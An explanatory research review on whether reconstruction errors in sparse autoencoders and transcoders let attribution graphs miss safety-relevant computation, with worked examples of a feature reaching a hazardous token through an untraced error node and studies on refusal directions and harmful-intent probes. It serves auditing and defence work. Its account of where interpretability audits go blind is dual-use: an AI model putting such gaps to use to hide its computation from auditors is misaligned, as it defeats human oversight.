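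A direction drawn uniformly at random does not reflect how unevenly real activations vary, and GPT-2 is less sensitive to such directions. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, had already tried to correct for this mismatch in related experiments. They drew random vectors v with the same mean and covariance as real activations and moved each activation x towards one of them, so the direction of movement, v − x, includes subtracting the original activation.

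Lee and Heimersheim showed that this subtraction is itself disruptive, so the earlier baseline was also unfair. Heimersheim has since added a note to the interim report saying that he is less confident in the affected results. The new baseline uses the difference between two random vectors, v₁ − v₂, which removes x. With this baseline, the effect of SAE errors was generally much closer to that of random changes. The two effects were nearly the same at layer 6, but gaps of varying size remained at other layers. Engels and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they write that the effect disappears under a better baseline.

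The correction removes a reason to think SAE errors are unusually harmful, but it doesn't show that they are harmless noise. Lee and Heimersheim got almost the same results when they replaced v₁ and v₂ with two real activations, and if activations are sums of features, the difference between two of them is a combination of real features. An error that disturbs the model as much as that combination does could easily contain real features too. A later post, *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs*, reports that models are more sensitive to changes along individual feature-like directions than to mixtures of them. An error consisting of one missing feature might therefore disturb the model more than an error of the same length spread over hundreds of features.

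### Does this hold for transcoders?

Most of this evidence, like the evidence on massive activations, comes from SAEs on the residual stream. Nobody appears to have published the same regressions, width curves or noise comparisons for transcoders, and the results may not hold for them. A transcoder's target is a nonlinear function of its input, so its error could have plenty of structure and still be hard to predict linearly from that input.

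*Sparse Transformer* (2026) directly compares transcoders and SAEs on a model designed so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. Researchers can therefore check each dictionary against the true vectors. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than that of an SAE trained on the MLP's outputs, and the average cosine similarity between each true vector and its closest match was 52.6% higher. This suggests that transcoders introduce less error of their own. However, the model's MLP outputs have no dense component by design, so the experiment can't show how a transcoder would perform on outputs that have one.

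Results from ordinary models are less reassuring. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested a replacement model that keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP and applies a trained linear correction to their output. It reproduced the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, despite a much higher FVU. Adding more terms lowered the FVU without improving the predictions. Some of the variance that transcoders are trained to explain evidently has little effect on what the model does.

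Many transcoder features also depend on the random start of training. When researchers retrained a transcoder with a million features from a different start, only about 22,000 features had a close match, and nearly half of those corresponded to single neurons in the MLP. If the features change this much between runs, part of the error probably does too, and that part would be an artefact of training. This is an inference from the features, not a measurement of the error.

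The same paper compares how transcoders and MLPs respond to small changes in their input. The Jacobian, written J, is the matrix that gives these responses. The transcoders' Jacobians agreed with the MLPs' mainly through the features that correspond to single neurons. Because the error is the MLP's output minus the transcoder's, its own response is the difference between the two:

change in error ≈ (J_MLP − J_transcoder) × change in input

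A change in an earlier feature can therefore systematically change the error wherever the two Jacobians disagree. The error is a constant in an attribution graph, so the graph cannot show this dependence.

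## Does the model's behaviour depend on what is in the error?

Finding structure in the error doesn't show that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that reading a property out of a model's activations supports only a weak claim about that property. A strong claim needs an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. For error nodes, the obvious intervention is to remove them and check whether the model's answers change.

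### Removing error nodes from a circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this in two open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They used SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer, and treated each SAE's error as a node alongside its features. (Unlike an attribution graph, their method also gives error nodes incoming edges.)

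Marks and colleagues used subject-verb agreement as their test task. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", because the verb must agree with "athlete". They paired each sentence with one whose subject had the opposite number, and measured the model's preference between the two verb forms as a difference in log-probability, m. Then they estimated how much m would change if a single node took the value it has on the other sentence. The nodes with the largest effects form the circuit.

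Circuit faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that a circuit keeps when researchers ablate everything outside it:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the full model's score. To get m(C), the researchers set every node outside the circuit C to its average value over the dataset, and to get m(∅) they do this to every node. With invented scores of 4.5 for the full model, 3.7 for the circuit and 0.5 for the fully averaged model, faithfulness would be (3.7 − 0.5) ÷ (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. Averaging keeps what the sentences share, such as their grammatical pattern, and removes what differs between them, such as whether the subject is plural.

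Marks and colleagues found that circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of each model's performance. But some of those nodes were error nodes, each a whole vector that could hold a lot of information, so they repeated the test without them. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful a circuit of any size could be. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage.

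Their evaluation of the Pythia SAEs puts the three kinds of error in the same order. They replaced the true activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, which amounts to dropping the error there, and measured the rise in loss:

| Where the SAE sits | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP output | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 |

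This ordering is unsurprising because a residual-stream SAE has much more to reconstruct. The figures also show that unexplained variance is a poor guide to causal effect. The SAE with the worst reconstruction, on one of the attention outputs, raised the loss by 0.01, while an MLP SAE that explained 99% of the variance raised it by 0.11.

Error nodes in an attribution graph hold MLP errors, so the milder result is more relevant to an auditor. But the effect may be larger in those graphs, because predicting an MLP's output from its input is harder than compressing an output that is already known.

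More reassuringly, ablating only a few features from a circuit in the same experiments was enough to eliminate the model's performance, even with every error node left in place. The errors therefore could not carry the task without those features. Removing the residual errors was also very damaging, so features and errors seem to have worked in series here. If a harmful behaviour worked the same way, an auditor would see at least some of the steps, though perhaps not how they connect.

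The 2024 version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* also notes informally that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs. One would expect this if some of the effect came from features that the weaker SAEs had missed or measured badly.

### A closer look at one circuit

Marks and colleagues could not interpret the error nodes directly. In their summary diagrams, they grouped some of the nodes with nearby features whose function they understood. This grouping is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't establish what the nodes contain. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by examining one of the Gemma 2 2B circuits. They did the work at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, and describe their results as preliminary and partial.

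The prompts were of the form "The girls that the assistants hate", after which the model has to choose between verb forms such as "go" and "goes". When the model has no clear preference between the verbs, m(M) is close to m(∅), and dividing by their difference to calculate faithfulness gives very large positive or negative values. The researchers therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model strongly preferred the correct form.

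For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, this cut average faithfulness from 0.833 to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the others. An auditor who saw only the average could easily conclude that the circuit explains half of what happens on every prompt.

In the circuit, attention moves information about the subject to the last token at around layer 16. An error node at layer 17 then feeds directly into a "plural subject" feature at layer 18, the most important feature up to that point. In earlier layers the error nodes mostly influence one another, and after layer 18 the error nodes' importance drops sharply. This suggested that the errors were helping to build the feature.

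To test this, Kutsyk and colleagues ablated the residual error nodes at the last token in all but the final two layers, where the nodes seemed to behave differently. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. Then, with the errors still ablated, they restored selected features to their values in the unmodified model. Restoring the "plural subject" feature alone was not enough, but restoring about 25 features at layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to roughly 0.75–0.85. Restoring features at layers 16 and 17 had little effect.

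Their summary says that restoring a narrow group of features can completely reverse the damage. That fits a variant in which they set the errors to zero, instead of to their averages, and restored the top 100 features at layers 16 to 19. Faithfulness then reached 1.0, which puzzled them because zeroing should move the activations further from those that normally occur in the model.

Ablating small groups of neighbouring error nodes in the early layers had little effect, leaving faithfulness between 0.8 and 1. Ablating the errors in layers 11 to 18 had the largest effect, cutting faithfulness to about 0.3. These figures may understate the errors' role because a model's other components can partly compensate for an ablation (self-repair).

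The restoration experiment shows that, on this task, a small set of visible features can do most of what the model needed the errors for. It doesn't show that the errors' only role was to produce those features. Once the model has an accurate signal that the subject is plural, it has most of what it needs to choose the verb, whatever else the errors contained. Kutsyk and colleagues acknowledge that a second route could run through the errors alone, and that the intervention may repair only the route through the features. They think their results make such a route somewhat less likely, but the missing 0.15–0.25 of faithfulness could be due to one.

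### Intermediate steps, missed features or damage repair?

The researchers favour an explanation called cross-layer superposition, an idea from Anthropic. A model may build a feature over several layers, with each layer adding part of it to the residual stream. An SAE trained on the finished feature would detect it at layer 18. At layer 14, say, only a fragment would exist, and an SAE might leave it in the error. The error nodes would then hold intermediate steps towards features that later become visible.

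That would be fairly reassuring for an auditor, since a computation that disappeared into the error would reappear a few layers later. But if a harmful computation affected the output before it had formed a finished feature, it might never appear in a form the dictionary could represent.

Kutsyk and colleagues consider two other explanations:

- The SAEs may simply have missed some features. The researchers find this odd because about a dozen SAEs in successive layers would all have to miss something as common as verb agreement.
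- The errors may hold redundant, older features that better ones displaced during training. But ablating the errors seems to do too much damage for this to be a mere side mechanism.

Neither objection is decisive. All the SAEs came from the same suite and had similar training, so they could easily share a blind spot.

To test their hypothesis, the researchers tried to train a crosscoder, a dictionary with one set of features shared by several layers. A crosscoder could in principle represent a feature's early fragments and its finished form as a single feature. The researchers had to stop because too many of the crosscoder's features never became active, so the hypothesis remains untested.

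A commenter on the post proposed a less interesting explanation. SAE reconstructions are not activations the model would normally produce, so removing the errors might just give later layers unfamiliar inputs that they can't process properly. The errors would then be necessary for the behaviour without containing any of the model's own mechanisms. The commenter suggested checking whether the linear or the nonlinear part of the error restores the behaviour.

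Taras Kutsyk replied that replacing an error node's value with its value from the opposite prompt shifts the model towards the other verb form. If the error only kept activations in a normal range, an error from the opposite prompt should do that about as well, without shifting the model towards the other verb form. The commenter agreed that this considerably weakened the objection, but thought the error could both keep activations in range and influence the verb form.

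This reply doesn't settle what the errors contain, however, because introduced error could produce the same result. If an SAE consistently underestimated the strength of a "plural subject" feature, the shortfall would differ between singular and plural prompts, and swapping it between them would push the model towards the other verb.

In the same project, the researchers also looked for "derived" features in the error, such as whether exactly one of two statements is true. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from activations. At first, probes on the error did better than probes on the full residual stream, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers fitted the probes with a better method. When they used truth probes to steer the model's true-or-false answers, the direction found in the error had less effect than one found in the full activation.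 They call the probing results inconclusive.

### When discarding the error improves prediction

A more recent experiment seems to suggest that the model predicts better without most of the error. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a single SAE on activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, taking each token's activation from the layer that contributes most to predicting the next token. When they replaced these activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the average loss fell by 0.20. With an ordinary SAE of the same sparsity, it rose by 0.10.

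To explain this, they compared the error with the prediction gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation most quickly raises the log-probability of the next token. They split each error into a part aligned with the gradient and a part orthogonal (at right angles) to it, and added each part back separately:

| Activation used | Loss | Change |
|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction | 3.778 | – |
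| Reconstruction plus aligned part | 3.667 | −0.111 |
| Reconstruction plus orthogonal part | 4.108 | +0.330 |

So the SAE discarded a little information that helped prediction and a lot that hurt it. The two changes add up to 0.219, close to the 0.20 difference between the reconstruction and the original activation.

Almost all of the error is orthogonal to the gradient, as expected for any random vector in a space of about 2,000 dimensions. But the error was even less aligned with the gradient than chance would predict, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.0103, compared with 0.0176 for random vectors. The reconstruction, at 0.0420, was more aligned with the gradient than the original activation was.

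The model's behaviour does depend on the discarded component, which Zeng and colleagues call "prediction-orthogonal". In their experiment, adding the whole orthogonal part moved the loss three times as far as adding the aligned part did. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and a very small orthogonal change would leave the loss as it was. The orthogonal part must therefore act through the model's nonlinear response to larger changes, which the gradient doesn't capture.

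A reconstruction can also lower the loss while changing the model's behaviour. The KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those made with ScopeSAE's reconstructions was 495 on the paper's scale, compared with 109 for the ordinary SAE. When Zeng and colleagues retrained part of ScopeSAE to match the original model's predictions, the divergence fell to 98, but the reconstructions then raised the loss by 0.07 instead of lowering it. An auditor needs to know what the original model would do, including its bad predictions, so a reconstruction that improves on the model can still mislead her.

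### Why average loss misses rare outputs

Next-token loss is also a poor guide to harmful outputs for a reason that a little mathematics makes clear. If z stands for a token's logit, the log-probability of the actual next token is

log p(next) = z(next) − log(sum of e^z over all tokens)

Let h be a hazardous token other than the next one. The derivative of log p(next) with respect to h's logit is −p(h), where p(h) is h's current probability. If p(h) is 0.0001, the prediction gradient barely reflects anything that promotes h.

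Now suppose that a component of the error adds 5 to the hazardous token's logit. The token's probability rises from 0.01% to about 1.5%, almost 150 times as high, but the loss at that position rises by only about 0.015. Averaging over ordinary text would dilute even this small rise. A researcher could correctly find that this component has no measurable effect on prediction, even though it greatly increases the risk.

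The agreement experiments measure something more specific than average loss, but their results apply only to the choice between two verb forms. An error node that doesn't affect the choice between "go" and "goes" might strongly affect whether a model refuses a request. Agreement is also among the most common patterns in English, so an SAE has many chances to learn the relevant features, yet Gemma still relied heavily on the errors. Rarer behaviour may well depend on them more.

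## Can a feature reach a harmful output through an error node without the graph showing it?

If the errors in the verb-agreement circuits helped to produce later features, something earlier in the model probably influenced those errors. An auditor who wants to rule out feature F as a contributor to a harmful output needs to know whether F influenced them. The attribution graphs that Ameisen and colleagues introduced don't show this, because they treat every error as a fixed quantity with no cause.

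### Why nothing leads into an error node

In the original model, the error at an MLP depends on the vector x that enters the MLP. If T(x) is the transcoder's prediction, then

error(x) = MLP(x) − T(x)

The local replacement model leaves out this dependence on x. It adds the error vector from the unmodified prompt, error(x₀), however much the features change. *DifFRACT* calls this stored error "a cached constant". An error node's edges, unlike a feature's, are not scaled by an activation.

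The method for computing edges has the same asymmetry. A feature has an input vector, which is the direction in the residual stream that activates it, and output vectors, which it adds to MLP outputs. To find the edges into a feature, researchers start from its input vector, work backwards through the residual stream and the frozen attention layers, and take the dot product with each earlier node's output vector. An error node has an output vector (the error itself) but no input vector, so this method can't find edges into it. Hanna and Ameisen class error nodes as source nodes, along with the token embeddings. That classification is right for embeddings, which have nothing before them in the model, but an error at layer 12 comes after eleven layers of computation.

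Researchers freeze the errors because an edge into an error node would have to pass through the MLP itself, which would bring back the nonlinearity that the transcoder bypasses.

### A worked example

Suppose a feature f at layer 5 has an activation of 2. The MLP at layer 6 writes 0.5 times f's activation along a direction h, and each unit along h adds 1 to the logit of a hazardous token. The transcoder predicts nothing along h. Assume also that nothing else in the model, including f itself, writes along h.

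On this prompt the MLP writes 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 along h. The transcoder accounts for none of it, so all of it goes into the error. The graph has an edge of weight 1.0 from the layer-6 error node to the hazardous token, and no path from f to that token. Setting f to zero gives:

| Contribution to the hazardous logit | f = 2 | f = 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Local replacement model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

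Adding 1.0 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7, so f could raise a 1% chance of the hazardous token to almost 3%. Testing f in the local replacement model would falsely reassure the auditor in the same way as reading the graph, because the graph is a diagram of that model.

The hidden step could also come earlier in the route. If the error activated a feature labelled "synthesis instructions", and that feature promoted the hazardous token, the graph would at least contain a worrying feature with an unexplained cause, but the auditor still couldn't follow the route back to f. Ameisen and colleagues describe a related problem, "chain-breaking", in which researchers can't trace a chain back past a step for which the dictionary lacks a feature. A CLT's shorter chains reduce this risk.

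### A small error node can hide a large effect

An auditor can't rule out a large contribution from f by adding up the edges from error nodes to the hazardous token. Each edge is a single number for the whole error vector, so contributions within it can cancel. Suppose that f contributes 1.0 along h through the error, and that another feature, g, causes the same MLP to write −0.9 along h, which the transcoder also misses. The error along h is then only 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. On another prompt, where f is active and g isn't, the hazardous token would get the full 1.0.

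A route can be missing from the graph even when the error is zero. Suppose f and g always had equal activations in the transcoder's training data. The MLP responds to f, but the transcoder has learned to respond to g and write the same amount along h. The transcoder's reconstruction on this prompt is perfect, yet the graph shows a path to the hazardous token from g and none from f. In the original model, f produces the whole effect, so an auditor relying on the graph would wrongly clear f.

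Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT could have no error on its training data and still have learned a different function from the original model's. It might then make large errors on unfamiliar inputs. Intervening on a single feature can produce such an input, because the intervention may separate features that normally occur together.

### Graphs with edges into the errors

Marks and colleagues treat SAE errors as part of the model's own computation, so an error in their circuits changes when its inputs do. They use derivatives to estimate how much each edge affects a chosen score, m. In the worked example, m could be the hazardous logit, and f would go from 2 to 0. The error changes by 0.5 per unit of f, and the logit changes by 1 per unit of error, so the estimated effect is 0.5 × 1 × (0 − 2) = −1.0. The graph would show the route as f → error → hazardous token.

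The route would still have an unlabelled step. The diagrams draw features as rectangles and errors as triangles, but they don't show what an error represents. Following the edges backwards may only lead to more error nodes. In the Gemma 2 2B circuit for verb agreement, for example, the early error nodes mostly influenced one another.

These edge weights are also estimates. The simplest derivative method underestimated the effects of nodes in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so Marks and colleagues used a slower one that combines derivatives from ten points between the two inputs. They then averaged the effects across examples and removed the weak edges. This could easily delete a route that matters on only a few prompts.

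The auditor also has to choose a hazardous output before she can define m. Recording only which features change the error and which outputs the error changes would not establish a route from f to that output. Both edges could exist because f affects a part of the error that concerns dates, while an unrelated part of the same vector promotes the hazardous token.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes an earlier design, which builds a graph from the strongest paths it finds. The paper notes that the edges into a node add up to the node's own attribution only if the transcoders have no error and the graph includes every path. It suggests adding error nodes to account for both shortfalls. Such a node would combine what the transcoder missed with what the search left out, which would make it even harder to interpret.

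Some newer graphs have no error nodes. These include the graphs in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), although the latter's local replacement model includes an error term. In the worked example, such a graph would have neither a path from f nor an error node contributing 1.0. The only clue would be that the contributions to the hazardous logit added up to 1.0 less than they should, and few readers would check this.

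### How much do the errors change?

This problem would be minor if real errors hardly changed when features did. Ameisen and colleagues tested this indirectly by making the same change to the original 18-layer model and the local replacement model at a single token position, then comparing the effects at each later layer. They changed earlier features in some tests and the residual stream directly in others. They froze the attention patterns in both models, so differences in attention patterns can't explain any disagreement.

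When the changed input x reaches the next MLP, the original model outputs MLP(x) and the local replacement model outputs T(x) + error(x₀). The difference is

MLP(x) − [T(x) + error(x₀)] = error(x) − error(x₀)

So one layer later, the two models differ by exactly the change in the error, apart from any effect of normalisation, which only the local replacement model freezes.

After only one layer, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, since a cosine of 0.8 implies a normalised squared error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The local replacement model therefore gets the direction of the change mostly right but a substantial part of the change wrong.

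The disagreement grows with depth. The direction gets gradually worse, while the size can become very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstructed the original activations better. An auditor therefore can't assume that a larger dictionary with smaller error nodes will respond more faithfully to interventions. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but in the largest ones it grew slightly faster over several layers.

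These averages show that errors respond to changes in the model, but not that the response affects any particular output. The response could be spread across many directions that have little effect on hazardous tokens. Ameisen and colleagues also note that these results seem to conflict with their case studies, where most interventions had roughly the expected effects. Those studies focused on strong effects already identified in the graphs and usually checked only the direction of the effect, so they were better at confirming visible routes than at finding hidden ones.

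### What happens when a prediction omits the change in the error

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured the effect of omitting this change in Pythia-70M. The main experiments used TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features at each position (16 of 32,768 in the public SAEs for this model). Li scaled down or removed one feature at layer 3, predicted the resulting change at layer 4, and used that to predict how the features at layer 5 would change.

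A theorem in the paper identifies what this prediction can miss. Let Δy be the true change in the layer-4 activation and GΔz the part that comes from changes in layer-4 features. The remainder, Δy − GΔz, is the change in the reconstruction error. If both steps of the model respond linearly to the intervention, a prediction that passes on only the features' part will miss

E J (Δy − GΔz)

in the scores that determine which layer-5 features are active. J describes how the model's next layer responds to a small change, and E is the layer-5 SAE's encoder. In the original model, layer 5 receives the effect of the error's change along with everything else.

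The table gives the median error for each method, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

| What the prediction passes on from layer 4 | Error at layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Feature changes predicted by a standard graph | 0.884 |
| Feature changes predicted by a graph that updates which features are active | 0.999 |
| Exact feature changes | 0.996 |
| Whole activation change, predicted from derivatives | 0.053 |
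| Whole activation change, recomputed exactly | 0.029 |

Knowing exactly how the layer-4 features changed was almost useless for predicting layer 5 without also knowing how the error node changed. Including the error node's change reduced the prediction error to about 5% or less.

Much of this failure is specific to TopK SAEs. When one active feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction jumps even if the true activation has barely moved, so the error jumps the other way. When an intervention changed which features were active, the reconstruction typically changed 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as the activation did. A lot of the change in the error therefore only offsets these jumps in the reconstruction.

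An SAE with the smoother ReLU rule doesn't have these jumps, but its features still accounted for a median of only 38% of the activation's change, measured along the direction of that change. The error must have accounted for the other 62%.

These figures probably overstate the problem for attribution graphs. In Li's predictions, everything passing through layer 4 has to go through an SAE, including information that the MLPs never touch. An attribution graph carries that information directly through the residual stream and needs the transcoder only for MLP outputs. The perturbation tests on CLTs are a better guide to the size of the effect in these graphs.

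Li also tested how well feature predictions carry over to behaviour, using subject-verb agreement. Li inserted the predicted features into the model at layer 4, kept the error at its old value and measured the change in the model's preference between two verb forms. The standard graph's predictions were off by 0.146 logits on average, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. The graph that updates the active features had predicted the feature changes much more accurately, but its output predictions were off by 0.285 logits. Its features changed by the right amounts, but because the error was held fixed, it didn't change to compensate as it would have in the original model.

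### Routes that have nothing to do with the error

A path may also be missing because the model's computation depends on where it attends. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question and to a feature active just after it, but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Interventions showed that three features active on correct answers were crucial. The researchers suspect that these features affect where the model attends, which the graph treats as fixed.

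The graph also leaves out inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. When a prompt contains a familiar name, the graph shows neither the "can't answer" features nor their suppression. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A feature that suppressed refusal could be just as hard to find without a suitable comparison.

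Interventions can switch features on as well as off. Across five public pairs of TopK SAEs, Li found that removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A graph that includes only the features active on the original prompt has no node for a feature that an intervention switches on. How much such a graph omits depends on the dictionary. With the ReLU SAE, features that switched on or off accounted for only about 5% of the squared change in feature activations.

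### What a missing path is evidence for

For a small change in F, its effect on a hazardous logit is approximately a sum:

total effect = effect through visible features and the residual stream + effect through errors + effect through attention patterns and normalisation

An attribution graph estimates only the first term. If the complete graph has no path from F to the hazardous token, the auditor has good reason to think F doesn't promote the token directly on this prompt, because the direct connections through the residual stream and the frozen attention layers are the same in the original model. She also has some evidence against routes through other visible features, though its strength depends on how faithfully the transcoders respond to changes. The graph doesn't bound the size of the other terms, and a larger change could also switch on features that the graph omits.

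Experiments provide some evidence that hidden routes are uncommon. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time and published scatter plots of the results for three prompts. Few pairs of features had low influence in the graph but a large effect in the model. A feature with a strong hidden route would usually appear in such a pair.

However, the way the researchers removed features would have hidden some routes. CLT features write to several layers, so subtracting a feature at each layer could count its effect more than once. To avoid this, the researchers calculated modified MLP outputs for a range of three layers, held those outputs fixed and let the model run normally only after that range. An MLP inside the range couldn't respond to the feature's removal, so its error couldn't change either. In the worked example, removing f over layers 5 to 7 would hold the layer-6 MLP's output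 at its old value and leave the hazardous logit unchanged. If f were removed at layer 5 alone, that MLP could respond and the logit would fall by 1.0.

The plots also show effects on features already in the graphs, measured with attention patterns frozen. They are reasonable evidence that a feature without a visible path seldom has a large effect on other visible features a few layers later. They don't test the much harder case of an unlabelled feature's effect on a rare hazardous token, on a prompt that the dictionary reconstructs badly.

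## Has safety-relevant information been found in the error?

No published study seems to have traced a complete, naturally arising route to a harmful output that runs mainly through error nodes, but several provide evidence about parts of such a route. Some show that the error contains information relevant to safety, such as whether a request is harmful. Fewer show that the model uses this information.

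### A refusal with no visible origin

The clearest example in an attribution graph is still the scrambled malware request, where error nodes kept Ameisen and colleagues from tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal to its source. The readable words at the start asked only for an office macro, an ordinary request, so the reason for refusing must have come from the scrambled part. Either the model deciphered it or the scrambling itself looked suspicious.

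So information about the danger passed through positions where the dictionary explained very little. The error nodes probably carried most of it, and the refusal features probably used it. Attention could in principle have carried useful information directly from the token embeddings, but a fragment of a misspelled word means little until the model has combined it with its neighbours. An experiment that replaced these error nodes with their values on a harmless scrambled request could settle this, but no one has reported one.

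In this case the hidden computation led to a safe answer, but the graph would probably have been just as blank over the scrambled words if the model had complied. An auditor would then have seen features for writing code appear at the start of the reply, but couldn't have traced what activated them.

The same dictionary captures harmful requests in normal English much better. Ameisen and colleagues point to "harmful requests" features in Haiku that take input from features for many specific kinds of harm. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) found something similar with SAEs, where features for harm sit upstream of features for refusal. Haiku's recognition of harm was therefore visible in the dictionary's features when the text resembled the dictionary's training data, but was mostly left in the error when it didn't.

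### The refusal direction and the SAE's training data

Even unscrambled text can be unlike a dictionary's training data. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both had 32,768 features, the same settings and 400 million training tokens. One was trained on the Pile, which is mostly web text and similar material, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations.

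They then checked how well each SAE reproduced the "refusal direction", a direction in the residual stream that earlier research had linked to refusal. To find it, they took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the activation x at the last token of each, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = average x (harmful) − average x (harmless)

Doing the same with the SAE's reconstructions gives a reconstructed direction, r̂. Since each activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its error, whatever r̂ misses has to be in the error:

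r − r̂ = average SaeError (harmful) − average SaeError (harmless)

This difference would be close to zero if the errors were unrelated to harmfulness. It was large for the SAE trained on the Pile. The chat-trained SAE's version of the direction was much closer to the true one.

An auditor would not have guessed this from the usual quality measures. On chat data, the two SAEs scored as follows:

| SAE trained on | Features active | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
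|---|---|---|---|
| Chat conversations | 57 | 81.2% | 0.39 |
| The Pile | 75 | 75.4% | 0.50 |

The Pile SAE and the chat SAE differ by only about six percentage points in explained variance. But when Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild the true refusal direction from each SAE's most relevant features, they needed more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to do better than a single feature from the chat SAE.

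The Pile SAE's features were also harder to interpret. The chat SAE's most important feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile SAE's top three included one that was often active at the end of an assistant's reply and one that responded to newlines, often in text about chemistry. The Pile SAE did have a feature for harm, but it responded to words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared, not to requests for help causing harm. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an SAE with 32,768 features to learn one for them.

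The error does not account for all of this, because it contains only what is missing from the reconstruction r̂. A concept spread thinly over dozens of features is still in r̂, although an auditor who inspects the features one at a time may not recognise it.

The model uses what the refusal direction represents. Kissane and colleagues removed various directions from the model's activations and tested the model on 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat SAE's best feature reduced refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction, while removing the Pile SAE's best feature reduced them less. However, they removed each direction whole, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the refusal depended on the portion that the Pile SAE left in its error.

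They describe the work as preliminary. It covers one very small model, one SAE per dataset and an architecture that many researchers have since replaced. But Krzyzanowski first noticed the problem in a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where the refusal direction was spread over many features, so it is not limited to Qwen.

An auditor should therefore check what text the dictionary was trained on before relying on a missing path. In these experiments, the text mattered more than the model. An SAE trained only on the base model's activations on chat data reproduced the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. Dictionaries built for a particular domain are one possible remedy, though they don't always recover everything.

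### Probing for harmful intent

A larger test from Google DeepMind shows the limits of that remedy. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some probes used the raw activation at layer 20, and others used only SAE features or the SAE's reconstruction.

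The training set had 4,046 examples. A second set of 3,850 examples came from different sources and included disguises absent from the training set. It also contained requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to put a dangerous-sounding sentence into capital letters. A probe that had only learned to detect alarming words would do badly on these requests.

The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Probes on the raw activation had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and just over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

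SAE features did worse. The best single feature could not even fit the training set. Probes that combined about 20 features did well on familiar requests but lost accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a probe on a few meaningful features would be less likely to fit accidental patterns than one on a whole activation vector.

The probes on the full reconstruction give the most relevant result for error nodes because they could use every active feature. With the standard SAE, they scored 0.0018 lower than the raw-activation probe on familiar requests and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. If these figures are AUROC, like the rest of the results, the chance of ranking an unfamiliar harmful request below a harmless one rose from under 1 in 1,000 with raw activations to about 1 in 20 with the reconstruction.

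A linear probe multiplies the activation by a learned vector w, so its score splits neatly into two parts:

w · x = w · Sae(x) + w · SaeError(x)

A probe for harmful intent could do almost as well without the error on familiar requests, but not on unfamiliar ones, so the error contained information that helped the probe to generalise. This is evidence that the error contains some information about harmful intent. It doesn't show that the error contains enough to detect harmful intent by itself, because Smith and colleagues didn't train a probe on the error alone.

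This result also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Smith and colleagues labelled a request harmful whether or not the model complied with it, so their probe can detect harmful requests almost perfectly even when the model answers them.

Training on chat data helped less here than it had with the refusal direction. After Smith and colleagues fine-tuned the SAE on chat conversations, the shortfall on unfamiliar requests fell by about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. The best single feature improved more. Adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant difference.

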